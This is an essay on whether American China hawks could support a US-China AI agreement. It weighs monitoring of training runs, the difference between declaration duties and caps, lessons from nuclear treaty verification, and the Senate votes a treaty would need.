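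Other hawks doubt that treaties restrain anyone. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It credits American promises of protection with doing more than the treaty to stop allies from building them. Such promises would not work on China, which is a rival.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that an effective safety agreement is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American retaliation for breaking the rules. That leaves room for a deal later, if the United States first extends its lead and makes China fear retaliation for cheating.

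### Which objections could better monitoring answer?

Better monitoring could resolve much of the complaint about inventory. Daley's agreement counts computing, which requires chips and electricity, rather than what a model might be used for, which nobody can count. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires officials to know where chips are. They cite a Singapore case in which three men allegedly lied about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. They also cite eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help enforce export controls, with or without an agreement.

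Hawks have a stronger case if the aim is to limit dangerous abilities. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25. Researchers have no comparable instrument for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The number of operations used in training is only a rough substitute, and it gets rougher as training becomes more efficient.

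Monitoring could also reduce the fear that only American companies would comply, because the secretariat would check the same kinds of records in both countries. But small hidden sites would still be hard to find, so some of that fear would remain.

The remaining objections would apply even if monitoring were perfect. Dodge and Hochberg recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Daley wants the two countries to agree on penalties in advance, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets, but a future president would still have to impose them.

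The objection that China wants to slow the United States is about an agreement's terms, not how it is monitored. The objection is serious against a cap but much weaker against requiring companies to declare training runs, which would slow American companies only if the paperwork caused delays. A preference for denying China chips doesn't rule out every agreement either, since an agreement could leave export controls unchanged.

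Dodge and Hochberg also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control between adversaries is politically impossible. The INF Treaty is strong evidence against such a broad claim. Moscow eventually violated the treaty, but only after destroying its declared missiles.

### What imperfect monitoring would still provide

Supporters of a deal do not need to show that China can be trusted. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if each country had enough confidence that the other was also constrained. Hawks could accept this and still say that the monitoring gives them too little confidence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is probably right for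 a company that opens its records, but it is more optimistic than the technical research supports when a government is hiding a data centre.

Daley's defence is more modest. He describes warning as a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that can make surprises less damaging. If the United States knew that China was about to train a much larger model, it would have time to strengthen its computer defences or speed up its own research. Such warning would help even if the United States could detect only the largest undeclared training runs.

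An agreement would also help American intelligence monitor Chinese AI. The United States will try to do this with or without a deal, but without one it has no Chinese declarations to check and no right to ask for access. Even a false declaration could be useful, because if China listed ten data centres and a satellite found an eleventh, American officials could demand an explanation. Dianne Feinstein made a similar argument for New START, though it did not persuade Christopher Bond.

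The first of this argument's two weaknesses is that a violation could be over before a dispute about it was resolved. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass a threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so a two-month dispute would outlast the training run. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and rapid challenges, but these require the technical methods that Baker and colleagues consider least ready.

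The second is that warning helps the country that is behind more than the one ahead. Daley concedes that a leader who expected a lasting and decisive advantage from AI would have little reason to join. An American hawk who believes the United States has such a lead could reject even a perfectly monitored agreement, because China would learn when the next big American model was coming.

### How the demand for certainty can grow

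Suppose a senator asks how the United States would know that a Chinese data centre had stayed below the threshold. Monitors would want to know how many chips it had, how the chips were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. But the same information could reveal which sites did military work and how quickly China could mobilize its computing in a crisis, so China would offer less than the monitors wanted.

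With less information, the monitors would be less certain. Opponents in Washington would cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would give China more reason to fear spying. Daley calls this a feedback loop. It would work in the other direction too, because China would want the same information about American laboratories, and the Pentagon would object.

Better technology can make the loop worse. Software that found an undeclared run in routine reports might also reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments or how reliable its chips were. A government deciding what to disclose has to consider what better software might extract from stored records years later.

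In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That would protect the model, but the run's size and timing would still be revealed, because the agreement exists to disclose them. Each country would also have to trust the other's hardware. Hawks are unlikely to believe a record signed by a Huawei chip, and China would have similar doubts about one signed by an Nvidia chip.

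Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. The first is to design monitoring systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what the systems collected and kept. The second is to have independent teams test ways of cheating under agreed assumptions and report their margins of error, so that an opponent can't treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement has failed. Neither would settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to study the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three approaches in November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* and found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more testing.

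Fear of spying has weakened verification before, when the United States helped to limit inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

### How the treaty record applies

The same monitoring could be used for a duty to declare training runs and a cap on their size, but a hawk would see the two rules very differently.

| Factor | What the treaty fights suggest | Duty to declare runs | Cap on runs |
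|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | Treaties pass more easily when it gives up little that it wants | Secrecy about its largest runs | Larger models, and perhaps its lead |
| How fast cheating pays | Senators worry less when cheating takes years to matter | Weeks or months, while American research continues | Weeks or months, while American companies hold back |
| Independent intelligence | Good for silos, poor for warheads | Good for large data centres, poor for what they run | The same |
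| Sponsor's party | Republican presidents have had an easier time | Trump's support would help | Trump's support would help, but he would be asking for more |
| Possible safeguards | New weapons, bigger budgets, better satellites | Chip controls, faster research, more intelligence | Chip controls and intelligence; faster research would undercut the cap |

An AI agreement would differ from the nuclear treaties most in how quickly a country could cheat. A new Soviet missile needed years of test flights, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was still years from operating when a satellite found it. Under a strict cap on AI training, the United States might have only weeks to respond to a violation.

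Undetected cheating would be less dangerous under a duty to declare training runs than under a cap, because American companies would not be holding back while China cheated. Colin Powell used similar reasoning for the Moscow Treaty, whose cuts the United States planned to make anyway. A hawk could therefore consistently accept weak monitoring for declarations and reject it for a cap.

Safeguards would be easy to find. In August two senators introduced four bipartisan bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from spies, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended similar measures that month. It called for stricter chip controls and a longer American lead, but also for research on verification, a fully verifiable data centre, and ways for intelligence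 agencies to monitor computing abroad without permission. It also recommended using the talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Unlike earlier safeguards, such as the Trident submarine that Nixon could promise senators, chip controls deny the other country something it wants to buy. China may therefore ask the United States to relax the controls as a condition of an agreement.

### Which hawks could be won, and on what terms?

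Hawks who care most about chips are probably the easiest to persuade, if export controls stay in place. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests keeping those controls out of the talks. A senator such as Tom Cotton might also want location tracking on advanced chips, which he has already proposed. Tracking would make the chip inventory more reliable.

A second group fears AI itself as well as China. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Because Hawley wants dangerous models tested at home, he might be more open to learning what China is training. But he also tried to ban joint research with Chinese companies, which suggests that he would accept declarations and inspections sooner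 than shared laboratories.

Hawks who would bargain from strength might want to wait until the American lead is larger, and would insist on penalties that take effect without further talks. At least some writers addressing a conservative audience favour a deal, including Mark Beall, whose May column for Townhall was reposted by QOSHE as *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

A ban on hiding data centres from satellites would be useful in an AI agreement and would require very little of the United States. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 33 arms control treaties and found seven clauses that banned concealment and ten that protected national technical means, such as satellites, all in bilateral agreements. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Hawks might prefer American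 inspectors to Daley's joint secretariat, though China would then want to send its own to the United States.

Some hawks would oppose an agreement however well it was monitored. Dodge and Hochberg object to binding the United States to an agreement with a government they expect to cheat, and no method in the table above can provide the absolute confidence that some senators demand. Seventeen Democratic senators have also asked for technological verification, so a president could not simply drop it to win over hawks.

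Trump could plausibly get an agreement to declare large training runs through the Senate that sits from January 2027 if he also kept the chip controls and paid for more intelligence on Chinese AI. If every Democrat in the new majority voted for it, a treaty would still need roughly 10 to 16 Republican votes, depending on the size of that majority. A treaty that capped training runs, with the same monitoring, would probably fail unless a serious accident first persuaded hawks that American models were also a threat.

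China might reject the terms that would satisfy the hawks. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to use threats to get a deal that binds both countries. Permanent chip controls might keep China in second place, though declarations would not. Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination, and being told that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."
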